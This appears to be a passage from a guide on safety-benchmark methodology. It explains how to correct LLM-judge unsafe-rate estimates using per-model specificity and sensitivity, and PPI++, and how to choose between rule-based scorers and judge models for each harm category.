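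Suppose two target models both have a true unsafe rate of 1.1%, but the judge model's specificity is 0.98 for the first and 0.96 for the second. The judge will flag about 5.0% of the second model's replies. Correcting that rate with the judge's specificity for the first model gives an estimate of 3.4%, about three times the true rate.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge's accuracy differed between two open models answering exam questions. For biology questions, sensitivity plus specificity minus one was 0.38 when Mistral Large judged Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 when it judged Gemma 3. Correcting the scores with labels shared between target models gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model. In simulations with a weak judge, the shared correction was worse than no correction when the judge's accuracy differed enough between target models.

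Fiedler's simulations favour a method called PPI++, whose coverage stayed close to nominal throughout. PPI++ starts with the unsafe rate among human-labelled replies from the target model itself, then adds a multiple of the difference between the judge model's unsafe rate on the whole run and its rate on the labelled replies. Lee and colleagues object that methods of this kind can be biased when the labelled replies are not representative of the run. Labelling a random sample of each target model's replies addresses this objection and supplies the labels that PPI++ needs.

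For a very safe model, 100 randomly chosen replies might include only one unsafe reply, which is too few to estimate sensitivity. The evaluator can still estimate specificity, which matters more at low rates, separately for each model, and can estimate sensitivity from other models' unsafe replies. The evaluator should report where the sensitivity estimate came from and show how the corrected rate changes if the sensitivity is lower.

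### Choosing a scorer

A pure scorer is the better choice when the harm is an event that the trace records, such as a sent file, a forbidden command or a known string. It takes little compute and is repeatable, and it may also be more accurate, as the results for leak replay suggest.

When scoring a reply depends on its meaning, a judge model is often the only affordable option. RAND, a US research organisation, reports that its best automated grader matched or beat a small pilot group of non-experts and used several orders of magnitude less time and money. But RAND's graders had average errors of between 9 and 25 percentage points. A fixed rule can be far worse, as with Garak's 2% accuracy on misleading claims. A judge model should read stored traces, and the report should give its error rates on human-labelled replies next to the result.

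A benchmark can use a judge model for some categories and other scorers for the rest. Erez and colleagues replaced Garak's scorers with the judge model one category at a time, starting where the gain was largest. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% after 17 replacements and fell to 89.3% when the judge model scored every category. The evaluator should choose the scorer for each category using labelled replies from a pilot, before seeing the main results.

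Follow-up questions to the target model are worth the extra randomness only if its answers are part of what the benchmark measures, such as whether an agent admits to a mistake when asked. Rerunning the trials is the right way to measure how much the replies vary or how a newer version of the model behaves, but it can't show whether the original verdicts were correct, because it produces different replies.
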